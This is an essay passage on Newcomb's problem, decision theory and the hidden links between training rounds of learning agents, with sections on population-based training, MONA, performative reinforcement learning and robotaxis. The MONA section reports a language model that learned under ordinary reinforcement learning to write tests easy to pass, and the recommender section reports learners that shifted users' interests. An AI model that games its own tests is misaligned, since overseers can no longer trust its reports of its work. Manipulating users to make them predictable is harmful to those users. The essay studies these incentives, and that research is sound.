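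Effingham's argument starts with a bet at ten million to one that a time traveller will kill his own grandfather in 1930. The traveller is healthy and determined, but the bet is foolish because he can't succeed, and something will stop him, however unlikely that would normally be. Effingham concludes that when an agent works out what would happen if it acted differently, it should hold fixed what it knows about the outcome. An unlikely event can then depend on a choice without any physical process connecting them, and he thinks CDT should treat this dependence as causal.

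Price proposes a similar revision for the standard Newcomb problem. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that a causal decision theorist can coherently keep two-boxing, even in the time-travel cases. This seems right for the standard problem, where nobody has brought back news of what the box contains. If "the choice affects the box" means only that an agent who one-boxes should expect a full box, two-boxers already agree. But they deny that the million would have been missing if a one-boxer had taken both boxes.

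### An agent that may be the simulation

A choice could also affect the prediction without backward causation. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, mentions that a predictor with full knowledge of an agent's decision process and its inputs could simulate the decision. If the simulation has the same experiences as the agent, an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the prediction in the ordinary way.

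With one simulation and one original, a credence of one half that you are the simulation seems natural, which is far above 0.001. But the simulation never receives real money, so whether it has a reason to one-box depends on how much it cares about the original's payoff.

Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and let *w* be the value it gives to a dollar for the original, compared with a dollar for itself. If it is the simulation, one-boxing puts a million in the original's box. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

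*s* × *w* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × 1,000.

An agent that cares only about money it will hold itself has *w* = 0, so it should two-box however likely it is to be a simulation. An agent that cares about both equally should one-box when *s* exceeds 1/1,001, which is slightly below 0.001 because the simulation doesn't give up a real $1,000. If *s* is one half, the agent should one-box when *w* exceeds 0.001 with the original payoffs, or 0.5 with the smaller ones.

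Newcomb's problem doesn't usually specify whose money counts if there are two versions of the agent. A program built to maximise the balance of a particular bank account would have *w* = 1, because its simulation would also act to maximise that balance. A person who wants to spend the money might not value someone else spending it as much.

The argument also requires a predictor that simulates the agent in enough detail to reproduce its experiences. A predictor that only studies past choices or looks for patterns in a brain scan doesn't create anyone who could mistake themselves for the agent.

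### What a record of correct predictions shows

Suppose an agent watches the predictor make one correct prediction after another and considers three explanations. The predictor might be lucky, with a 50% chance of being right each time. It might foresee each choice perfectly. Or each choice might determine the contents of the box, perhaps through a hidden trapdoor. At first, the agent thinks luck is overwhelmingly likely, and foresight 100 times as likely as influence.

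| Explanation | At the start | After 4 correct forecasts | After 20 correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 98.99% | 86.0% | 0.01% |
| Foresight | 1% | 13.9% | 99.0% |
| Influence | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.99% |

After four correct forecasts, the credence in influence has passed 0.1%, so CDT recommends one-boxing. After twenty, one-boxing is better by about $8,900.

The agent's credence in influence rises because the record rules out luck. But foresight and influence would produce the same record, so foresight remains 100 times as likely, and no number of correct forecasts can raise the credence in influence above about 0.99%. A perfect record can lead the agent to one-box only if the agent initially thinks influence more than 1/999 as likely as foresight. If it had started out thinking foresight a million times as likely as influence, the record could never have led it to one-box.

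What the agent knows about the predictor's methods should therefore matter more than the length of the predictor's record. If independent witnesses guard the box from the moment the predictor seals it, a trapdoor becomes much less plausible. If the agent has seen only the results, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trick doesn't seem excessive.

Hoang's model shows what a record can measure instead. His predictor has all the agent's information and more. It calculates a probability ω that the agent will one-box and fills the box with that probability. Suppose the agent's own probability of one-boxing is *p*, and it expects ω to equal *p* on average. The chance of a full box given one-boxing then exceeds the chance given two-boxing by

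Var(ω) / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

where Var(ω) is the variance of ω from the agent's point of view. The formula gives the share of the agent's uncertainty about its choice that the predictor's extra information removes. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when this share exceeds 0.001. If *p* is one half, it is enough for the predictor's forecasts to be equally likely to be 0.484 or 0.516.

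Hoang calls such comparisons counterfactual, but he calculates them from conditional probabilities alone, without the interventions that causal models use. His result therefore concerns what a choice indicates about the box. A causal agent can accept that the predictor removes 99% of its uncertainty and still be almost certain that it can't affect the prediction.

### A causal agent that keeps losing

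Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a repeated game in which this combination of beliefs leads to losses. In each round, the agent picks "zero", "one" or "leave". Leaving ends the game with no further loss. If the agent picks a digit, a near-perfect predictor forecasts which one. If the forecast is wrong, the agent wins 3 and the game ends. If it is right, the agent loses 1 and plays again.

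Armstrong's causal agent treats the prediction as unaffected by its choice, so it picks the digit it thinks the predictor is less likely to have predicted. It gives itself at least a 50% chance of winning, which makes playing worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Leaving is worth 0, so the agent plays. It almost always loses, then reasons the same way in the next round. Against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it loses 1 an average of 99 times before it wins 3. Lewis's reply that the riches were reserved for the irrational doesn't defend the agent here, since it could have left at any time and lost nothing more.

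Defenders of CDT reply that the agent's beliefs are at fault. CDT selects an act given a model of the world, so an agent that keeps a model its losses contradict has failed at learning. With a better model, the agent would take seriously the possibility that its choice affects the prediction.

But a small credence *c* in influence isn't enough to make the agent leave this game. Suppose the agent thinks both digits are equally likely if it can't affect the forecast. Playing is then worth (1 − *c*) × 1 − *c* × 1 = 1 − 2*c*, so the agent leaves only if *c* exceeds one half. A run of losses can't raise *c* that far if the agent started out thinking foresight more likely than influence. An agent that correctly believes the predictor foresees its picks without being affected by them will therefore keep playing.

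Armstrong's remedy is to let the agent learn its causal model from its own results. The agent would come to model its choice as a cause of the prediction, and would then leave the game. Kosoy's learner one-boxes for much the same reason. A two-boxer would call the learned model false, but using it saves the agent from the losses.

Another reply is that the agent should treat its own leanings as evidence. If it leans towards "one", the predictor has probably forecast "one", so it should lean towards "zero", and so on. One defender of CDT concludes that the agent can't form a stable estimate and should walk away. However, the estimate is stable when both digits are equally likely, and playing then still seems to be worth 1. The agent is right to play if it can toss a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, because it then loses once on average before winning 3. If the predictor can foresee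 the result, the agent goes on losing.

Some adversarial predictors cause trouble for every decision rule. Hoang imagines *n* closed boxes and a predictor that puts the prize in a box the agent thinks it has at most a 1/*n* chance of choosing. Any agent that is unsure of its own choice must then expect to miss the prize with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*. Armstrong's game causes more trouble for CDT in particular, because it has a safe exit that the causal agent refuses.

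### Exploration as an experiment

A learner can explore at random instead of relying on a passive record. This is something like a medical trial, in which researchers assign treatments at random so that differences between patients don't bias the comparison. For example, a learner could play 1,000 rounds, two-boxing in 100 of them chosen at random and one-boxing in the rest.

| Predictor | Full boxes in the 100 two-boxing rounds | Full boxes in the 900 one-boxing rounds |
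|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | About 90 | About 810 |
| Foresees the random draw | 0 | 900 |

Against the policy-based predictor, the box is full about 90% of the time after either act. The learner can infer that its act has little or no effect on whether the box is full as long as it keeps this policy, but it has to try a different policy to learn what would happen under that one.

The experiment measures even the act's effect imprecisely, because random variation over 1,000 rounds can easily produce a difference of six percentage points in how often the box is full. This hardly matters with the smaller payoffs, where the act would have to change the chance of a full box by 50 points to make one-boxing worthwhile. With the original payoffs, a change of 0.1 points is enough, and the learner would need about four million rounds for a change that small to be twice its standard error.

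When a random draw determines the choice and the predictor foresees the draw, the prediction matches the choice every time. In an ordinary randomised trial, this would be overwhelming evidence that the choice affects the outcome. Here it shows only that the choice and the prediction are correlated, because both depend on the draw. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the general point that a randomised trial reveals an act's causal effect only if the predictor couldn't have foreseen the assignment.

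A better experiment would produce the random number after the predictor has sealed the box. The agent might roll a ten-sided die and two-box only on a 1. If the predictor can't foresee or affect the roll, and the agent can't affect the box, the predictor's best strategy is to forecast one-boxing every time. It would then have a 90% chance of being right in each round and about a 10⁻⁴⁶ chance of being right 1,000 times in a row. If it did this, the agent should conclude that its choice affects the box or that the predictor can foresee the die. The less plausible it is that anyone could foresee the die, the more the result favours the first explanation. An ordinary record of correct forecasts, without the die, can't favour that explanation over foresight in this way.

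Against the copying predictor, the effect of an act appears only in the next round's box, so the learner also has to look for it there.

### Two probability models

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are using incompatible probability models. If *y* is the agent's choice and *g* is the predictor's guess, there are two ways to write the probability of both:

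- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) P(*y*)
- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) P(*g*)

A one-boxer, called Fearful, assumes that the agent sets P(*y*), the probability of each choice, and that the predictor sets how reliably its guess matches each choice. If the match is reliable enough, the agent should always one-box. A two-boxer, called Realist, assumes that the predictor sets P(*g*), the probability of each guess, and that the agent sets P(*y* | *g*), the probability of each choice given the guess. The agent can't see the guess, so P(*y* | *g*) must be the same for both guesses. Two-boxing then brings $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever P(*g*) is.

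Suppose an agent one-boxes 90% of the time, and the predictor guesses either choice correctly 99% of the time. The agent then one-boxes in 99.9% of the rounds where the predictor has guessed one-boxing, but in only 8.3% of the rounds where it has guessed two-boxing. The choice and the guess are therefore correlated, which contradicts Realist's assumption that they are independent. Wolpert and Benford prove that the same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, unless the agent always makes the same choice. They conclude that Newcomb's problem has no single answer until someone specifies which model applies.

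They also say that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. It is irrelevant to the conflict between the models, but one-boxing pays Fearful more only if the accuracy is above 50.05%. Since neither model includes time, their analysis also covers a predictor that guesses after the choice. In that case, Fearful worries that the predictor can observe the choice, while Realist is confident of hiding it.

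A learner can tell which assumption fits only by exploring, that is, by varying its act. Its acts will be independent of a policy-based predictor's guesses, as Realist assumes, but will always match the guesses of a predictor that foresees the draw, as Fearful assumes.

Wolpert and Benford consider it an advantage that their analysis doesn't need the concept of causation. But without causation, the analysis leaves out the view, held by many two-boxers, that an earlier state of the agent causes both the guess and the choice. The guess can then match the choice 99% of the time, as Fearful assumes, even though the choice has no effect on the guess. A probability model can't distinguish this case from one where the predictor watches the choice.

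### Separating the act from the rule behind it

A causal graph can show this distinction because its arrows run from causes to effects. MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs, which include both a decision and the rule that produces it. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule affects both the act and the prediction, which together determine the payoff. No arrow connects the act and the prediction.

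Each of the main decision theories involves a different question about this graph, and each question requires a different kind of evidence. In EDT, the question is what to expect on learning that the agent has taken a certain act, which also gives information about the rule and therefore about the prediction. In CDT, the question is what would happen if something outside the graph set the act. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. In a version of CDT called *updateless CDT*, the question is what would happen if something set the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

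| Theory | How to find out what it needs to know | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Observe what similar agents choose and receive | One-box |
| CDT | Assign acts at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee | Two-box |
| Updateless CDT | Assign decision rules at random | One-box |

Against a policy-based predictor, the player's rule for choosing affects the prediction, but the act itself doesn't. Both causal claims can therefore be true in the same game, and we needn't conclude, as Wolpert and Benford do, that the problem is badly posed. If the predictor foresees a random draw, the causal graph also needs an arrow from the source of randomness to the prediction.

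MacDermott and colleagues recommend that a prediction should always depend on the agent's rule instead of its act, because otherwise the description of a game can contradict itself. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the agent's rule is to one-box only if the million is missing. If the predictor fills the box exactly when it expects one-boxing, its prediction will always be wrong. The predictor can avoid this by predicting only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

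Nobody yet knows what experiment to run for *functional decision theory* (FDT), a prominent theory that tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. FDT and updateless CDT agree in Newcomb's problem but differ in a prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical code. FDT recommends cooperating because the other program's output would change too, while updateless CDT recommends defecting because physically altering one program's rule leaves the other unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues say there is no formal account of how an agent could discover, even in principle, what would follow if its code produced a different output everywhere.

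### What the experiment varies

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug. The pharmacist varies the treatment and measures recovery, while the decision theorist varies something about the agent and measures how much money it gets. Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to vary the agent's act or its decision theory.

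He uses Joyce's version of the problem to show what happens if we vary the act. On Monday, a psychologist offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, the psychologist deposited a million dollars in your bank account if he expected you to refuse. If we hold the bank balance fixed and vary only the answer, everyone who accepts ends up $1,000 richer than if they had refused. The same is true if the psychologist reveals the balance before you answer.

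We could instead vary the decision theory, giving some agents a theory that recommends refusing and others a theory that recommends accepting before the psychologist makes his predictions. If he predicts perfectly, each agent in the refusing group gets $1,000,000 and each agent in the accepting group gets $1,000. Greene stresses that this experiment also measures a causal effect, so someone can endorse one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning. An evidential decision theorist would leave the predictions uncontrolled and compare the average winnings of people who accept and people who refuse.

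This is close to MacDermott and colleagues' distinction between setting an act and setting a rule, and it explains how each side can cite a sound experiment. But the result also depends on when the experimenter assigns the theories. If she assigns them on Sunday, after the deposits but before the offer, agents with the accepting theory end up $1,000 richer, just as when she varied the acts. Greene's experiment favours one-boxing because agents receive their theories before the psychologist examines them. At that point, causal decision theorists also recommend committing to one box.

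## Whether rounds of training and deployment are independent in practice

Designers who train an agent over many rounds often want each round to be independent of the others. They can reset the environment between rounds, hide past choices from the agent, or set its discount factor to zero. These measures change what the agent observes or which rewards it counts, but a history-based predictor can still use the agent's choice in one round to predict its choice in the next, unless the reset also erases the predictor's record.

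### What the learner sees and what the predictor keeps

Designers usually assume that nothing important carries over from one episode to the next, but they also decide where an episode ends. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training a language model for long work tasks, describes episodes in which the system rewrites the model's context, the text the model works from. Each rewrite starts a new segment, but the episode continues and produces a single reward at the end. The designers could have ended the episode at each rewrite instead, and then the work done in one episode would have affected the work in the next.

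With the copying predictor, which fills the box only if the agent one-boxed last time, what a learner learns depends on whether it counts rewards from later rounds. Suppose the payoffs are 10 and 5, and one learner sees its last choice and has a discount factor of 0.9. Two-boxing gets it 5 more now, but one-boxing puts 10 in the next box, which is worth 9 now, so it learns to one-box and earns 10 a round. A second learner treats each round alone and ignores the 9, so it learns to two-box and earns 5 a round.

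Learners between these two are less predictable. If a learner has a discount factor of 0.9 but can't see its last choice, the result depends on how it estimates future rewards. Ignoring exploration, the possibilities are as follows.

| Learner | Later gain it counts for one-boxing | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its last choice, discount factor 0.9 | 9 | One-box |
| Sees its last choice, discount factor 0 | 0 | Two-box |
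| Can't see it, discount factor 0 | 0 | Two-box |
| Can't see it, discount factor 0.9, adds its own estimate of the next round's value | 0 | Two-box |
| Can't see it, discount factor 0.9, adds up the rewards that actually follow | 9 | One-box |

The fourth learner can't tell whether a round's box is full or empty, so it adds the same estimate to both acts. The fifth has no more information, but the rewards it adds up are higher after one-boxing. Hiding past choices therefore makes some patient learners two-box but not others.

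For all five learners, the box is always full after one-boxing and always empty after two-boxing. The rounds are linked in every row of the table, even where the learner cannot represent the link.

### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners with a discount factor of zero would still give up present reward for later reward. They describe their game as a prisoner's dilemma between a learner and its past self. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round. The four possible rewards are −1, −½, 0 and ½. Adding 1 to each and multiplying by 10 gives 0, 5, 10 and 15, so this is Newcomb's problem with the smaller payoffs and a copying predictor, where cooperating corresponds to one-boxing.

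Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always two-boxed, as the designers intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and, after a set number of rounds, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often one-boxed, although each still had a discount factor of zero and received the same rewards as before.

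Selection can favour one-boxing even if no learner values the future. Suppose one learner switches to one-boxing while all the others keep two-boxing, and selection uses the rewards from the second round after the switch. The one-boxer gets 10 in that round and the others get 5, so selection copies the one-boxer. Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over the interval. This produced one-boxing only when the interval was longer than one round.

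Population-based training sometimes produced one-boxing even when it replaced learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picks up a correlation between one-boxing and having a full box, since a learner that one-boxes now probably also one-boxed last round. They illustrate this with five learners that all one-box until one switches. The two-boxer gets 15, and selection copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the copy also gets 15 because it has inherited a full box, but the original gets 5. If we continue the example under the same rules, both two-boxers get 5 in the third round while the three one-boxers get 10, and selection begins to replace the two-boxers.

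The result in this example depends on where the learners start. If all five had begun by two-boxing, a lone one-boxer would have received nothing, because its box would have been empty, and selection would have removed it at once.

Krueger and colleagues found that a value-based learner can also one-box without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero and 10% exploration one-boxed most of the time. In those runs, its estimates for the two acts stayed almost equal, at about 9.3 on the Newcomb scale. When the learner switched to two-boxing, the boxes soon became empty and its estimate for two-boxing fell again. A similar cycle keeps some averaging learners near one-boxing against a policy-based predictor. But the researchers had to start the learner with a full first box and one invented memory of two-boxing for a payoff of 5, because without a start of this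 kind it always learned to two-box.

### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. Several learners play in separate copies of the environment, and each moves to another copy after every round. If a learner one-boxes, the full box goes to whichever learner arrives next. One-boxing reduces the learner's own reward by 5 and gives a competitor 10, so it lowers the learner's rank in the population.

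In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping environments reduced one-boxing to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with replacement after every round, which still one-boxed up to 20% of the time. No Q-learner one-boxed most of the time when its environments were swapped.

The rounds remain linked under this remedy because each choice fills or empties a later box. The learners would each earn 10 a round if they all one-boxed, and they each earn 5 when they all two-box. Swapping only ensures that when one learner gives up reward by one-boxing, a different learner collects the resulting full box.

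It also failed in a more realistic simulation, in which learners recommended news articles to ten types of user. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and changed how likely that type of user was to return. The learners had to predict what users would click, and they could do better either by predicting well or by making the users more predictable. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests more. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

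Swapping had little effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this simulation because the audiences grow apart, so the best recommendations for one may not be the best for another. They call the simulation extremely crude, and they built user drift into it. The simulation therefore shows that an outer loop can increase user drift where it is possible, but not how large the drift is on real platforms.

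### Short-sightedness as a safety measure

Krueger and colleagues studied when short-sighted training fails to produce short-sighted behaviour. More recently, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used such training deliberately in *MONA*. They reward each step of a task without counting what happens afterwards, so a learner gains nothing by preparing a later trick.

In one experiment on MONA, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were very easy to pass. Under MONA, the model's reward for writing tests didn't include its later reward for passing them. This model scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

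A MONA learner can still choose actions that help in later rounds, because an overseer adds a bonus to the reward for each step based on how useful the overseer expects it to be later. Against the copying predictor, an overseer who understood the game could add 9 to the reward for one-boxing. One-boxing would then yield 4 more than two-boxing in the present round, so a learner with a discount factor of zero would choose it.

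The overseer has to give this bonus before seeing the result. Farquhar and colleagues found that if approval depends on outcomes, the learner can again learn multi-step tricks. If the overseer waited to see whether the next box was full, for example, the learner would in effect be collecting part of the next round's reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may reduce performance and they consider the current risks limited.

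They also warn that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour disappears, since a model might have picked it up elsewhere. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, similarly argues that a model with a short-sighted training objective may still learn to behave in a far-sighted way.

A designer can also state the discount factor to a language model in words. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports a repeated donation game in which language-model agents reasoned about the discount factor before deciding whether to help another player. The researchers tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and most models cooperated more at higher values. The agents gave more weight to later rounds, but the rules connecting the rounds stayed the same.

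A model can also recognise a link and fail to act on it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), language models run a simulated business where running out of stock drives customers away. In one run, an untrained model misread a single normal order of onions and repeatedly switched off its protection against shortages over the next two days. This left customers short by 441 kg and cost the business $4,177 in lost custom.

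The researchers then rewarded the model for earning more by the end of the quarter than a reference run from the same starting point. After this training, the model mentioned the effects of running out of stock in its reasoning about as often as before (85.6% of the time, compared with 84.7%), but it more consistently kept its commitments to protect customers. The training lasted only four updates of 16 runs each, but the result suggests that a learner's choices can change a good deal while its description of the links between rounds hardly changes.

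### Links through the next model

A deployed language model's conversations can affect later models, because users publish some of its answers and developers may train the next model on them. The rounds may therefore be linked even though the model often starts each conversation without any memory of the others. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, point out that developers trained GPT-3.5 on web text that included GPT-3 answers users had chosen to share.

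They simulated this process with a small model, Qwen3 4B, and 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains. After each generation, a program added the correct solutions to those from earlier generations and kept only the shortest one for each puzzle. The researchers then trained the next generation on this collection. By the fifth generation, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as the original in two domains and five times as many in the third.

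Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on the answers people keep is a special case of reinforcement learning, where kept answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Repeated deployment can therefore add an outer loop of reinforcement learning that no one designed, with users' preferences as the reward. They worry that this reward could conflict with safety training.

This outer loop alone doesn't favour one-boxing. In the experiment, an earlier model's solution could displace a longer one from a later model, but earlier answers never changed the planning puzzles or which solutions counted as correct. For the loop to favour something like one-boxing, one model's answers would also have to change users so that they later kept more answers from similar models. Krueger and colleagues' news simulation has an effect of this kind.

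### Retraining against the last policy's predictions

Early methods in performative reinforcement learning repeatedly retrain a policy on data from the environment that the last policy produced. Suppose the first policy in Newcomb's problem one-boxes 95% of the time, against a predictor that knows this. In the resulting data, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the designer deploys a policy of always two-boxing, and the predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. Even if the designer still tests one-boxing now and then, two-boxing still earns 5 more in the new data, so further retraining changes nothing. The final policy earns 5, whereas always one-boxing would have earned 10.

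This is the same ratifiable policy that value-based learners can converge to. The designer treats the forecast as fixed while changing the policy it depends on, much as the training of Kimi K2.6 held the other copies' behaviour fixed.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that repeated retraining converges if the designer penalises policies for concentrating on a few acts, and the penalty is strong enough compared with the environment's reaction. In Newcomb's problem, with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities, retraining chooses to one-box with probability

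½ − 5/(2λ),

or never if λ is 5 or less. The forecast doesn't appear in this formula, because two-boxing is better by 5 whatever the predictor expects. Retraining therefore settles after one step at any λ. The general theorem guarantees convergence here only when λ is above 240. At that point, the penalty makes the learner one-box about 49% of the time and earn about 7.4. The learner earns more than 5 only because the penalty pushes it towards even odds, and it still hasn't taken the predictor's response into account.

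The loss isn't always this large. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two acts whose rewards are ½ − εθ and ½ + εθ, where θ is the probability of the first act and ε is less than ¼. Never taking the first act is stable and yields ½. Taking it a quarter of the time yields ½ + ε/8, an improvement of less than 0.04.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies environments that may react abruptly. The learner draws a whole policy at random for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. This helps in the hiding game, where a searcher looks wherever the agent is more likely to be and no single policy is ratifiable. Suppose that in each episode the agent picks at random between two policies, one that hides in the first place 51% of the time and one that hides there 49% of the time. It escapes in 49% of episodes,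 and no fixed policy could escape the same searches more than 50% of the time, so the mixture is almost stable.

Always two-boxing remains the only stable choice in Newcomb's problem even when the agent can mix policies. Suppose the agent draws "always one-box" half the time and "always two-box" otherwise, and the predictor responds to each draw. The mixture earns 7.5 on average. Mandal's test compares this with what another policy would earn in the environments that the mixture produced. Always two-boxing would earn 15 from the full boxes and 5 from the empty ones, an average of 10, so the mixture isn't stable. Mandal states that the other policy "does not receive its own performative effect". If the test included that effect, always two-boxing would earn only 5.

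Mandal also mentions work on environments that adjust gradually or respond to the history of deployed models. Gradual adjustment can make a better policy look worse at first. Suppose a company that has always deployed two-boxing programs switches to one-boxing, and the predictor moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards the new policy with each deployment. One-boxing earns 2 in the first deployment, then 3.6, 4.9 and 5.9 in the next three. It earns more than two-boxing from the fourth deployment on, and its total is higher after the sixth. A company that judged the change by the first deployment would go back to two-boxing.

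### Cars that other drivers expect to give way

Bell and colleagues describe self-driving cars whose known caution other drivers exploit, which is a practical case of an environment that reacts to a policy. They cite real reports of this behavior and describe Newcomb's problem as a simple version of the situation. Driving assertively corresponds to one-boxing. Letting someone cut in safely corresponds to two-boxing, because it is the better response to any given driver but encourages more of them to cut in.

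In a single encounter, other drivers resemble a policy-based predictor, because they know how such cars usually behave but not what this one will do next. They learn how the cars behave from earlier encounters and from the news, so over months they also resemble a history-based predictor. Bell and colleagues add that most of a car's surroundings respond only to what the car does, so the comparison applies to only part of driving.

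The links between encounters are easy to miss because their effects are spread across the fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 identical cars, and other drivers expect assertive driving at the rate the fleet has shown it over its last million encounters. With the smaller payoffs, one assertive choice lowers the payoff by 5 now and adds a millionth to the chance of a full box in each of the next million encounters. This raises the fleet's expected later payoffs by 10 in total, but those of the car that made the choice by only about 0.01. The company would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive assertively, but a car that learned only from its own journeys would have almost none. Most of the benefit goes to other cars, just as it goes to other learners under context swapping.

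In 2021, Bell and colleagues asked readers to imagine that such cars were common. By August 2026, robotaxis were everyday technology in about a dozen big American cities, according to Domonoske's *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026). She reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found that cars from Waymo, the largest operator, crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The study supports the view that the cars are safe, but it doesn't measure how often other drivers take advantage of them.

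There is weaker evidence that Waymo has changed its cars' driving style. Eschaton's *About That Safety Thing* (2025), a blog post, quotes an unnamed press report that the cars used to be the politest on the road but now bend traffic laws and lose patience with pedestrians. The report compares them to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of. The quoted passage gives no figures, and Waymo might have made the change simply because hesitant cars are slow.

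To measure how other drivers respond, the company could make the whole fleet more assertive in some cities, for long enough that local drivers noticed, and leave it unchanged in others. It would need the comparison cities because traffic also changes for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that a learner's own effect on its data is normally mixed with seasonal changes, new policies and market forces.
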